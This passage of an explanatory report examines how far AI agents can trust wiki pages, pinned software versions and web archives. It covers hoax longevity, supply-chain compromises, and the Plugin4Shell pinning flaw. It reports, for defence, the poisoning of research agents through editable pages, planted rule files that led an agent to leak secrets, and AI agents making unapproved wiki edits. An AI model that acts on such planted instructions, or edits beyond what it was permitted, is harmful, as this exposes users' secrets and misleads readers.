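The median edit lasts an hour and the average is about four days. But if a reader comes across one of these false statements at a random moment, there is a 92% chance that it is one that stays up for a year. Long-lived errors probably sit on quieter pages, which reduces the effect. If the ten worst edits were on pages with a tenth of the usual traffic, they would still account for 53% of the times a reader saw false text.

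### Hoax articles

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), the largest study of long-lived falsehoods, shows the same pattern. It examined 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Volunteer patrollers check each new article, and the study measured the time from that check until someone flagged the hoax. Editors flagged 90% within an hour, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

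By a rough calculation from these percentages, the hoaxes that editors caught within a day account for at most a little over 1% of the total time all the hoaxes spent online. The 4% that lasted over a month account for at least 85%.

Half of the hoaxes that survived their first day lasted at least another month, and 18% lasted at least another year. Hoaxes that lasted longer tended to get fewer views a day but more in total. The median hoax that lasted at least a week got three views a day, but 375 got more than 1,000 views in total and 24 got more than 10,000. In five months of server logs, no one followed a link from another website to the median hoax, though 7% of hoaxes had five or more such links that people followed.

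The true survival times are probably longer, because the study could include only hoaxes that somebody had found. Kumar and colleagues' own detection program found an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had been on Wikipedia for almost seven years.

The study also tested whether people could recognise a hoax by reading it. Raters saw 320 pairs of articles, each containing one hoax and one genuine article of similar length and layout, and could not search the web. They identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect articles that were short or had few links, although the successful hoaxes in the study were nearly twice as long as genuine new articles.

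The program scored 86% on the same pairs. Using only an article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing, because the researchers had matched the pairs on appearance. Its advantage came from information outside the text, such as the creator's earlier edits and whether other articles already mentioned the subject. An agent that receives only the text of a page also lacks this information, although a current language model may know enough about the subject to spot some of the hoaxes that fooled the raters.

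Hoaxes may also last longer when their creators build a record first. Accounts less than an hour old created 60% of failed hoaxes, 25% of hoaxes that lasted at least a month and drew regular readers, and about 3% of genuine articles. Older accounts may attract less suspicion, or their owners may know better how an article should look.

### Planted errors

Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact in an otherwise true article, so Kumar and colleagues could not count those. A few people have instead planted small errors and timed their removal, with very different results. In an early test, Alexander Halavais added false details, such as an Oscar for the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under*. Editors removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

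That result may be too favourable. Editors who find one bad change often check the same user's other changes, so one discovery may have exposed several errors. The philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to limit this effect in a test described in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). His raw data, *Fibs in Wikipedia*, lists 36 false statements in articles about philosophers and their works. Within 48 hours, editors reverted 15, flagged three as doubtful and left the other 18 alone. Even so, on two occasions an editor who found one fib went on to undo the next two, so more might have survived if Magnus had hidden the connection between them better.

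*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008), a summary of the study, reports a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, which covers only the fibs that editors dealt with. The median across all 36 fibs would be about two days or longer.

One of the surviving edits added a claim that the philosopher David Hume wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol. Nobody challenged it for 52 hours. Then a vandal filled part of the article with obscenities, and the editor who removed them noticed the wrestling claim and flagged it two minutes later.

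Magnus (2023) repeated the earlier test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and got "surprisingly similar results". Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of Wikipedia, ran a longer test. He put errors into 31 articles, and half were still there after more than two months, according to a 2015 Washington Post article republished by the news site IOL. In *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, Durusau (2015) quotes Kohs's own summary, in which 63% of the errors lasted for weeks or months.

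These experiments show that plausible errors can last much longer than ordinary vandalism. They don't give a general survival rate for false edits, because the samples are small and the experimenters chose both the pages and the lies. A more careful attacker's edits might last even longer. The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's own newspaper, distinguishes false statements with no reference from those that cite a nonexistent source or a real one that doesn't support them. Magnus's fibs seem to have had no references, which gave editors an easy reason to remove them.

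In *Editors, sources and the go back button*, Avieson credits Wikipedia's editors and sourcing rules with keeping false health claims out during the COVID-19 pandemic. But editors may not check every sentence, even on a popular subject. Kohs estimated that more than 100,000 people had seen one of his surviving errors, in the article on inflammation.

That estimate is also the basis for the main ethical objection to these experiments. The experimenter misleads readers who never agreed to take part, and volunteers have to remove the errors. Leaving a false medical claim online for two months is hard to justify when the result is a percentage from 31 articles. Studying past hoaxes avoids this harm, but it misses errors that nobody has found.

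### Old errors and circular sources

Patrollers concentrate on new edits, so a statement that becomes wrong later may get little attention. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. About half were added before the retraction, and another fifth were added afterwards without a warning that the paper had been retracted. These problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years.

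The researchers counted a correction only if editors removed the citation or put a warning in the article's text. They did not count notices in the reference list, so some readers had a warning sooner than the median suggests. But a program can automatically match citations to public databases of retractions, and no such database exists for invented facts about Hume.

Some false statements gain sources while they remain on Wikipedia. In 2011, a prankster credited the invention of the toaster to a university friend, Alan MacMasters. Inverse uses the case to explain circular sourcing, in which a journalist copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and an editor later cites the journalist's article as proof. An invented Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, appeared in books before editors deleted his article after nearly ten years. That was the longest a Wikipedia hoax had lasted until another reached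 ten years and one month, according to Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years*.

An agent that checks Wikipedia against other websites may find only copies of the same error. A source published before the statement entered Wikipedia is better evidence, because it can't have copied the statement from there.

### AI-written edits and edits aimed at AI

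Language models make it easier to write a convincing hoax. Most of the failed hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied were nearly plain text, without the links and information boxes of a normal article. A model can add links and boxes in seconds. *TSM-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that about 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. Many of those may be accurate, but editors still have to spend time checking them. According to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), English Wikipedia now has a rule for quickly deleting AI-written pages that no person has reviewed.

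AI agents have also made edits. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI ran, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). None of the edits were on pages that general readers would see.

Other edits may be meant for agents to read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave research agents 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The researchers then simulated adding a short promotion for an invented product or business to one such page. When the search engine returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the agents' reports mentioned that product or business.

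Zhang and colleagues changed only the search results their own agents received, to avoid misleading anyone. So the experiment doesn't show how long moderators would have left the text on a live page, and Wikipedia's editors might well have removed an obvious advertisement. Excluding all pages of this kind stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

### How a wiki keeps its versions

Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, keeps old versions of a page as follows.

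1. When someone saves an edit, the software stores the whole page as a new revision, with a number, the time, the editor's account or other identifier, and usually a short comment.
2. The page's ordinary address shows the newest revision, except on wikis that hold edits for review.
3. To revert an edit, an editor saves the earlier text again as another new revision. The bad revision stays in the history unless an administrator hides or deletes it.
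4. A permanent link contains a revision's number, so it keeps leading to that revision after the page changes.

Readers can also use a page's history to see exactly what an edit changed. In *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (2026), Mantzarlis describes nine accounts that edited articles about candidates in five closely contested US districts. A sockpuppet is an extra account that hides who is behind it. On September 21, one of the nine deleted a description of an Arizona candidate as a "moderate Democrat". Mantzarlis links to that edit by its number, 1375979045, so readers can see the deleted words even if the article has since changed.

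A permanent link points to the text of one revision, but MediaWiki normally fills in the current versions of that revision's images and templates (shared blocks of text such as warning boxes). An agent that needs the exact page therefore has to store a copy of what it received.

### Review before an edit is shown

Some wikis also hold new edits until someone has reviewed them. The German Wikipedia does this with Flagged Revisions, which Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*. Edits by trusted users normally appear at once. Edits by new or unregistered users go into a queue, and readers see the last approved revision until a reviewer approves, corrects or reverts the change. The English Wikipedia uses a similar system, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale. Elsewhere on the site, edits normally appear before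 anyone has checked them.

Tran and colleagues compared 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each introduced Flagged Revisions. They counted edits that readers could see and that editors later reverted. The monthly number fell by 1.78 standard deviations for unregistered users, which is large compared with each wiki's usual variation, and by nearly as much for people making their first edit with an account. The change for returning users was smaller and not statistically significant.

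This is good evidence that review keeps readers from seeing ordinary vandalism, but it provides little evidence about sleeper edits, because a falsehood that a reviewer approved and nobody later reverted would not count as a failure. Reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obviously poor work, and may not check every fact. The system also trusts accounts with a good record. The German Wikipedia promotes users automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments, and a patient attacker could reach that with harmless corrections.

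In the hoax study, patrollers on the English Wikipedia flagged 12,901 hoaxes but missed 2,692, about one in six. Editors also wrongly flagged 960 genuine articles as hoaxes before clearing them. Patrollers checked 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, but a backlog can build up. In 2015, according to IOL, 5,476 pages were waiting for review, the oldest for 111 days.

### Which revision should a program read?

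People have had the least time to check the newest revision of a page. A program that ignored new articles until a day after patrol would avoid about 92% of the hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied. Waiting a month would raise this only to 96%. Waiting probably helps less against small errors in existing articles, since half of Magnus's fibs were untouched after two days.

The program also has to consider the age of the statement, because a ten-year-old article can contain a sentence that somebody added this morning. The revision history lets the program find when the sentence first appeared, which account added it and what else that account has done. On a wiki with Flagged Revisions, the program should request the approved revision, because the newest one may still be waiting for review.

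An older revision has had more time for review, but it keeps any error that editors have since corrected. If a program had saved a permanent link to the Hume article 50 hours after Magnus's edit, it would still be reading the wrestling claim years later, even though an editor flagged the claim a few hours after the program saved the link. Before relying on a sentence from an old revision, a program can look for it in the current one. If the sentence is gone or now has a warning, the edit comments may explain why.

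## What does pinning a version guarantee, and when does it fail?

A permanent link to an old wiki revision is a kind of pin, but the reader has to trust the wiki to return the same text every time. A pin that uses a digest doesn't need that trust. At approval, the operator's software saves the digest d = H(content(u, t_c)), where H is the hash function. Before each use, it downloads the source again, computes the new digest and refuses the download unless

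H(content(u, t_u)) = d.

If a file's SHA-256 digest matches the pinned digest, the agent has, for all practical purposes, the bytes the operator approved, even if they came from a stranger's server. But a match is no evidence that those bytes were safe when approved, that a particular person wrote them, or that a program will behave the same way tomorrow. Attackers get around pins mostly by exploiting these limits or software that never compares the digests.

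### Commits, lockfiles and web scripts

Git, which most software projects use to keep their history, identifies each commit (a saved state of the whole project) by a digest of 40 hexadecimal characters that developers call its SHA. Git computes a digest for every file, then one for each directory from the names and digests of its contents. The commit's digest covers the top directory's digest, the author, the date, the message and the previous commit's digest. Changing one letter in any file therefore changes the commit's SHA, so anyone who records the SHA has pinned every file in the project.

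Git normally uses SHA-1, which is weaker than SHA-256. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 digest. That method would mostly help an author who prepares a harmless and a harmful version together, and Git now detects files made with it. The known ways around commit pins are much simpler than breaking SHA-1.

A lockfile pins packages. A project might accept "version 2.1 or later" of a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The lockfile records the version selected, its source and its digest, and does the same for every package that version depends on. The strict install command, `npm ci`, installs exactly what the lockfile lists, while the ordinary `npm install` may rewrite the file. A project whose lockfile listed version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have received the harmful 1.0.16 until somebody updated the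 file.

Horstman's *github-copilot-cli* updates a similar record for GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. It changes the version number from 1.0.9 to 1.0.12 and replaces the SHA-256 digest for each kind of computer, since the Linux and Mac programs are different files. A colleague can see from the edit that the pin has moved, but still has to look at the new program before approving it.

Web pages can pin the scripts they load from other companies' servers. Under Subresource Integrity, a web standard from 2016, the page's author writes the script's digest next to its address. The visitor's browser downloads the script, computes its digest and refuses to run it if the digests differ. The standard covers scripts and style sheets but not the page itself, so it doesn't protect an agent that reads a page whose text has changed.

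### Public logs of digests

All of these pins depend on what somebody first downloaded. A publisher could give a reviewer one file and a victim another under the same version number. Each would pin a different digest, and neither would see a mismatch.

The programming language Go has had a defence against this since 2019. Google runs a public checksum database, which is a log of the digest of each version of each public package. Go's download tool consults it by default:

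1. When somebody first asks about a version, the database fetches the package, computes its digest and adds an entry to the log.
2. When a user's tool downloads a version that the user's project has no digest for, it computes the digest and requests the log's entry.
3. If the two differ, the tool refuses the package. If they match, it saves the digest in the project, where it serves as an ordinary pin.

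The user also needs to know that Google is giving everyone the same answers. The log therefore hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, is left. The root depends on every entry. To prove that an entry belongs under a given root, the server sends only the neighbouring digests on the path from the entry to the root, about log₂ N for a log with N entries, or about 30 for a billion entries.

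The tool stores the last root it received and checks that the next one extends the same log, so Google cannot rewrite an old entry without detection. Google could still keep separate logs for two groups of users, but it signs each root, so anyone who compared roots from both groups would have proof of the deception.

A log of this kind ensures that everyone gets the same version, but that version may be harmful. In February 2025 the security company Socket described a counterfeit of BoltDB, a popular database package for Go. The attacker had published a harmful version in 2021, waited until Go's download service had stored a copy, and then changed the project on GitHub so that the same version number pointed to harmless code. People who read the code on GitHub saw nothing wrong, while Go's tool kept installing the harmful copy, whose digest matched the log. A reviewer has to read the files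 that the tool will install, which may differ from those on the project's page.

### When the label moves

Many projects pin by label instead of by digest. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as testing and publishing code, lets a project reuse steps that other people wrote. The project can name a step by its commit SHA or by a version tag such as `v4`. A tag is a label attached to a commit, and by default anyone who can write to the repository can move it to another commit.

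In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a step that lists which files a proposed change touches. They moved its version tags to a malicious commit that printed projects' passwords and access keys into their job logs. More than 23,000 repositories used the step, and the security company Endor Labs later counted 218 that had leaked secrets. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), a contributed article promoting a webinar by the security company Chainguard, teams that had pinned a SHA were unaffected.

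This is the clearest recorded success for pinning, but a team that updated its pin to the newest commit during the attack could still have lost its secrets.

Movable labels are convenient enough that even security advice uses them. Red Hat's August 2026 guide to securing Claude Code plugins warns maintainers that an intruder can move a tag to a malicious commit, and it recommends a GitHub setting that prevents this. But its sample job for publishing a package calls another project's step by the label `release/v1`. If someone moved that label to their own code, the code would run during publication, which the guide calls the most sensitive operation in a plugin's life.

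### A pinned commit by an unknown author

A SHA identifies a commit's content but not the project the commit belongs to. On GitHub, a fork (someone else's copy of a project) shares storage with the original, so GitHub may serve a commit that exists only in the fork as if it came from the original.

The Hacker News reports that attackers used this technique in March 2026, after hijacking Trivy, a widely used security scanner. They planted malicious code that appeared to come from GitHub's official step for downloading a project's files, and labelled it a security fix. In May, attackers used the same technique against the step actions-cool/issues-helper and stole credentials from the jobs that ran it. A team that pinned such a commit would have had a valid pin to the attackers' code. GitHub lets administrators require pins across an organisation, but that rule only checks that the reference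 is a 40-character SHA.

GitHub's lockfiles for these jobs, generally available since October 28, 2026, close part of this gap. They record the commit of every step, including steps that other steps call, and accept only commits on a branch of the named project. An intruder who can write to a branch of the real project can still get past them. GitHub also notes that locking "does not determine whether the dependency itself is safe".

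Signatures address authorship more directly. Red Hat recommends Sigstore, a free system in which a publisher proves an identity, such as a GitHub project, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher uses it to sign the release, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The publisher has no long-lived key for a thief to steal and can check the log for signatures it did not make. An operator can then require both the approved digest and a signature from the expected project. A signature alone does not pin a version, because the same publisher can later sign a different file.

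### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace can review one commit of a plugin and pin the plugin to it by recording its SHA in the marketplace's catalogue. In Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR published on September 17, 2026, four coding agents read the correct SHA and asked Git for that commit, but did not confirm that the files Git supplied belonged to it. AIR found that someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make Git supply different files while the agent still reported the approved version.

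To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs access to the plugin's repository, either as its author, as a thief with a maintainer's password, or as someone who has taken the repository over. A pin is supposed to guard against these people, so the flaw removed most of its value. AIR showed that where automatic updates were on, the user did not have to click anything.

The fix is a short check. After fetching the plugin, the agent uses Git to check which commit the files on the disk belong to and stops if it isn't the pinned one. The four vendors responded very differently.

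| Agent | Fixed version | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1.179 | Released on June 16, 2026. Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day, but the release notes don't mention it. |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.146.0 | OpenAI lists the change in its public changelog. AIR verified the fix on August 12. |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None reported | By late September, the changelog had no entry about checking the installed commit. |
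| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google told AIR on August 4 that it is retiring the program and will not patch it. |

AIR had warned all four vendors in June. By September 18, none had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier companies use to find which of their programs need updates. A company that uses the release notes to decide whether to update Claude Code would have had no reason to install 2.1.179 promptly.

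Copilot users are in the worst position because they may reasonably rely on its pinning feature. According to GitHub, version 1.0.70-0 of Copilot's command-line program introduced pinning plugins to an exact commit, and GitHub's documentation says that changes to a plugin's branches don't affect a pinned install. Until GitHub shows that Copilot checks the result of a pinned install, a company can keep its own reviewed copy of each plugin in a repository that the plugin's author cannot write to.

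AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent's software turns a pin into files. That seems right, though AIR also says customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected.

### Whether plugins carry pins at all

Red Hat's guide describes Claude Code's plugins differently. It states that updates have "no version pinning, no content hash", so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the project's default branch at that moment. This can't always be true, because Plugin4Shell bypassed existing pins.

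According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a catalogue entry for a plugin in a Git repository can include a commit SHA but doesn't have to. If the entry names no commit, branch or tag, Claude Code installs from the default branch. This largely settles the matter, since Red Hat describes the default and AIR describes marketplaces that specify a commit. Red Hat's wording is too sweeping, but its warning applies to every plugin whose entry lacks a pin. Users can check whether a plugin is pinned by reading its catalogue entry.

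The strength of the pin depends on how the plugin is distributed.

- A zip archive can have a SHA-256 digest in its catalogue entry. Claude Code checks every download against it and refuses the install if they differ. This digest is optional too.
- A plugin from npm can have an exact version or a range. With a range, a later install may bring a version that nobody reviewed.
- A plugin can also be the output of a command on the user's own computer. Claude Code runs the command again in every session, and the plugin's version number does not hold it in place.

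Anthropic describes a plugin as "pinned" to the version in its entry, but this only means that users receive an update when the version text changes. The version field contains no digest, so two people can install different files that are both called 2.1.0. If the publisher replaces a faulty archive and updates its digest but forgets to change the version, existing users keep the faulty copy.

The marketplace's maintainer, not the user, chooses the pins. The catalogue itself can follow a branch or tag but cannot be pinned to a commit. Someone who breaks into the catalogue can therefore replace an approved SHA with another, and even a fixed version of Claude Code will install the new commit and correctly report that it matches the pin. A company that wants to control its own pins needs its own catalogue, with a second person approving each change.

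Claude Code ties approval to exact content in one narrow case. A plugin's entry may contain a command that obtains a password for the download. Claude Code shows the user this command and the archive's address, and refuses to continue if either changes before the user accepts, ignoring changes to the query at the end of the address. An agent could apply the same check to any approval.

### An approved version that was already harmful

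XZ Utils is a set of compression tools on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021 and gradually became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the service that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ and reported it on March 29.

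A pin to xz version 5.6.0 would have matched every time, because the harmful file was the one the project released. A public log would have confirmed that everyone had the same file. The release also had a valid signature, since Jia Tan was authorised to sign. Pinning protected only those still on an older version, including most stable Linux systems.

The backdoor's encrypted code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive that Linux distributors download. A reviewer who read the commit and then pinned the archive would have pinned a script she had not read. Requiring every archive to be built automatically from a public commit would have made the script harder to hide. But the disguised test files would have met that requirement, and a patient maintainer might have found another way to activate them.

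Waiting a few weeks before pinning a new release gives others time to find such a flaw. This would have worked here, because Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, but he found it by luck while measuring something else.

### Content that varies by visitor

Polyfill.io supplied scripts that give old browsers features they lack. Its server sent each visitor only the code their browser needed. Because the script varied between browsers, a page could not pin it with Subresource Integrity.

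In February 2024, a company called Funnull acquired the domain. In June, the security company Sansec reported that the service was redirecting some mobile visitors to betting sites. More than 100,000 websites were loading the service's scripts. The malicious code ran only on certain devices and at certain hours, and stayed inactive if it detected a site administrator, so site owners who looked for the problem were unlikely to see it.

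Subresource Integrity accepts several digests, so a publisher with three fixed variants could list all three. Polyfill.io had too many combinations for that, and kept changing them as browsers changed. Website owners had to give up the tailoring and either host one fixed script that covered every browser they wanted to support or remove the script. By 2024 most browsers no longer needed the script.

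An agent has the same difficulty with any page that a server generates for each request, such as search results or a page that shows the visitor's name. The agent may still be able to pin the part that matters, such as one paragraph or one command, if software can extract it reliably.

### A pinned program that loads something else

A digest covers the bytes of a file but not what those bytes cause a computer to fetch. AIR's landing-page skill, for example, never changed, but the documentation it linked to did. For ordinary software, The Hacker News describes the same problem in a GitHub step that uses Docker, a system for packaging a program with everything it needs. The step's SHA may be fixed while its instructions make Docker rebuild the package each time from the newest versions of other people's code.

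The extra material can also come from the user's own files. Red Hat describes how the company Pluto Security tested Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's open project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel the model trusts. Pluto wrote five harmful rule files that looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak secrets from the user's computer. The plugin's own files stayed the same throughout, so a pin on Hookify would have matched each time.

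Anthropic closed the report because it considers this the intended behaviour. In its view, a user who tells Claude Code to trust a folder also trusts the instructions inside. That position is defensible, but few people who click "trust" on a colleague's project are likely to realise that they're also approving future versions of its files.

A pin has to cover everything the source loads. To list what an add-on loads, an operator can run it in a test environment without network access and see what fails, though this won't reveal downloads that happen only under certain conditions. Each item needs its own pin or a local copy. If neither is possible, the operator has to assume that item can change, even if everything else is fixed.

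### Pinning what a tool claims to do

Users of a remote MCP server can pin only text, because the server's program runs on someone else's computer. As Red Hat points out, what the server returns can change without a commit or a review. A plugin that names such a server by its address fixes only where the agent sends its requests.

The agent's software can at least pin the server's tool descriptions. In 2025 Invariant Labs, the company that demonstrated the rug pull, released a scanner that does this. The software computes a digest of each tool's name, description and accepted inputs when the user approves them, and warns the user if a digest later changes. It has to put the fields in a standard order first, because a server can send the same fields in a different order. It also has to flag new tools, since their text can affect how the model uses the approved ones.

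Pinning the tool's description would have caught Invariant's own attack but not postmark-mcp, whose description never changed. A lockfile could have kept users on an earlier version of postmark-mcp, but only because it was a package installed on their computers. If its author had offered the same tool as a remote service, neither pin would have helped.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed a more thorough scheme in June 2025, called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). It would work as follows:

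1. The publisher writes a definition of the tool, with a version number and the permissions it needs, and signs it.
2. The agent's software verifies the signature, shows the user the permissions and stores the definition that the user approves.
3. At each later connection, the software compares the current definition with the stored one.
4. If the definition or the permissions have changed, the tool needs a new version number, and the software asks for approval again before using it.

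The signature makes it harder for a stranger to pass off a counterfeit as a well-known company's tool, which a digest alone cannot prevent on the first visit. It adds little protection against a publisher who turns malicious, because that publisher holds the signing key. In that case the renewed approval provides the protection, and plain digests can trigger that too. The permissions are perhaps more useful. If the user has allowed a currency tool only to read exchange rates, and something other than the tool enforces that limit, a dishonest update can do less harm.

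Neither a digest nor a signature on the definition shows that the server behaves as described. An operator who needs that assurance has to run a pinned copy of the server's program, or restrict what the agent sends to the server and how the agent uses the replies.

Skills are easier to pin because they are files, but their standard leaves pinning to others. The Agent Skills specification, as published in December 2025, describes a skill as a folder with a main text file and a few fields such as a name, a description and a licence. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, calls the specification "quite heavily under-specified". It has a free-form field where an author can write a version number, but no field for a digest.

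A digest inside the skill would not have helped much, because the skill's author could change it too. The digest should be stored in the marketplace's catalogue or on the user's computer. It has to cover the whole folder, since a harmful command can be in a second document, as in the Paperclip attack.

### What each kind of pin fixes in place

| What the operator records | What stays the same | What can still change |
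|---|---|---|
| A tag or branch | The label | All the content, if somebody moves the label |
| A version number | The number, and the content too if the registry forbids reuse | The content, where the publisher can reuse the number |
| A Git commit SHA | Every file in the commit, if the software checks what it received | Anything the files download when they run |
| A lockfile with digests | The listed packages and the packages they need | Anything those packages download when they run |
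| A Subresource Integrity digest | One script or style sheet | The page around it, and other scripts it loads |
| An entry in a public log | The digest that everyone gets for one version | Which version the publisher recommends next |
| A publisher's signing identity | Who can issue an accepted release | The content of the next release |
| A digest of a tool's description | The text that the model reads about the tool | The tool's program and its replies |
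| A remote server's address | Where the agent sends its requests | Everything the server returns, and who owns the address |

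## Can a web archive show what a page said when it was checked?

A saved digest lets an operator confirm that a stored copy of a page hasn't changed, but it won't convince anyone else that the page ever contained that text, because the operator could have made the text up and computed a digest for it. In a dispute, a customer or a court would rather see a copy from somebody with no stake in the outcome, and the usual source is a web archive. The largest is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which had saved a trillion pages by 2025.

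### How an archive saves and rebuilds a page

Most archives work in roughly the same way:

1. A crawler, the program that fetches pages for the archive, requests the page and then the images, style sheets and scripts that the page uses.
2. The crawler writes each exchange to a file in the WARC format, the standard one for web archives. As Archive-It's *The stack* explains, the file holds the requests, the server's responses and their full content.
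3. When a reader opens the snapshot, replay software rewrites the page's links so that they lead to archived copies, and the reader's browser puts the page together from those.

ISO's WARC standard, *Information and documentation* (2017), requires each record to have an identifier, a length, a date and a type. Digests are optional, and some tools, such as the crawler wpull, compute them with the older SHA-1 algorithm. Digests help an archive find files that a failing disk has damaged, but they don't protect against tampering by the archive's own staff, who could change the digests too.

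Each part of an archived page has its own record, so the parts can have different dates. The date at the top of a snapshot belongs to the main file, while an image may come from months later. According to Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel were the first to notice such mismatches. The title of their 2015 paper states its result, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*.

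A newer logo on an old page hardly matters to an agent that quotes a paragraph, but the mismatch is more serious when a script fetches the text. Many sites send a nearly empty page, then use a script to request the content as a separate data file, often in JSON format. As the title of *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) suggests, an archive can replay the right page with the wrong data, so a snapshot dated March might show a price from June.

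### Finding the copy nearest to a date

*HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) describes the Memento protocol (RFC 7089), which gives software a common way to request old copies of a page from archives. The software sends the page's address and the desired time to a TimeGate, a service that can look up which copies exist. The TimeGate picks one and redirects the software to it, and the reply includes the time of that copy. In the specification's sample headers, the requested time is May 31, 2007, at 20:35, and the copy is from 18:47 the day before.

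The archive selects the copy that best matches the requested date, so the software must check whether the returned date is close enough. A copy from 26 hours earlier may be fine for a company's history page but useless for a share price. The software can also request a TimeMap, a list of all the copies the server has a record of. If the last copy before Monday and the first one after it contain the same sentence, the page probably contained it on Monday too, an inference similar to the one in Jones and colleagues' drift study.

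Under the protocol, an archive that labels a copy with a past date promises that the copy will no longer change, but nothing enforces the promise. Van de Sompel and colleagues leave the honesty of archives outside the specification. They also note that two honest archives can hold different copies from the same moment, because a server may respond differently to their crawlers.

Most public archives support the Memento protocol, according to the Memento Project. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which hosted the project, also ran a service that searched more than 25 archives at once, but the laboratory closed the project in September 2025. The protocol doesn't need a central service, so an agent's software can still query each archive separately.

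Several archives save pages on request, so an agent doesn't have to rely on a crawler having visited at the right time. The Wayback Machine has a Save Page Now feature for this. Perma.cc, which Harvard's Library Innovation Lab runs, offers ten free links and charges for more.

Saving a page can also reveal its address to strangers. Kirchner and colleagues had each of eight archives save 195 test pages with unguessable addresses, then counted requests from unrelated programs. Within a week, these programs had made 2,759 requests for the pages saved with Perma.cc, which publishes a list of its new captures, and 95 for those saved with the Wayback Machine. An agent should never send a public archive an address that contains a login token or a customer's name.

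### What an agent should record

Suppose an agent is helping a customer on March 3, 2025. It opens a shop's returns page, quotes one sentence and keeps this record:

| What the agent's software stores | In the example |
|---|---|
| The address, and any redirect | The shop's returns page, no redirect |
| The time of the download | 14:05:10 GMT |
| The server's response, in a WARC file | 48 kilobytes |
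| The SHA-256 digest of that response | 64 hexadecimal digits |
| The quoted passage and the sentences around it | "Customers may return unopened items within 60 days." |
| The address and time of a public copy | A Wayback Machine snapshot from 14:05:52 |

A year later the live page says 30 days, the shop denies ever saying 60, and an auditor opens the record. The stored response contains the sentence and matches its digest, so she knows that the agent quoted the file correctly and that the file hasn't changed since somebody computed the digest. She still has only the operator's word that the shop sent the file.

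The snapshot also contains the sentence, which is much better evidence against the shop. The shop's server apparently sent the same promise to the archive's crawler 42 seconds after the agent's download. The auditor has to trust the archive for the text and the time, and she can't rule out that the server sent the agent something different.

If the snapshot said 30 days, she would have a harder problem. The shop might have edited the page in those 42 seconds, or its server might show different terms to visitors from different countries. The operator might also have forged the stored file. Snapshots from the weeks before and after would help her choose between these explanations, but might not settle the matter.

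She should compare the passages, because the digests of the two copies will almost never match. The archive rewrites links and often adds a banner, and the shop's server may put a new session number in each response. Even a single snapshot can look different from one year to the next. In *The Disintegration Loops*, Nelson (2026) shows that a page Perma.cc saved in 2019 looked different when he opened it in 2026. He attributes this to improvements in the replay software, since the stored files had surely stayed the same. A changed digest of a replayed page is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Many archives can also supply the stored files without the rewriting, and a digest of those is a better test.

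The operator could also have written the whole record last week and dated it 2025. *Challenges in Timestamping Archived Web Pages* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2017) discusses preventing this by recording a page's digest in a blockchain, a public ledger whose old entries are very hard to change. Its example is a NASA page on carbon dioxide in the air, held in a private archive that *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) names "Michael's Evil Wayback". The archived copy showed 406.31 parts per million in August 2017 and 270.31 in October, because the archive had tampered with it for the demonstration. A digest recorded in August could have exposed the change. But a timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so it wouldn't expose a page that was forged before it was timestamped.

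### Pages that archives don't have

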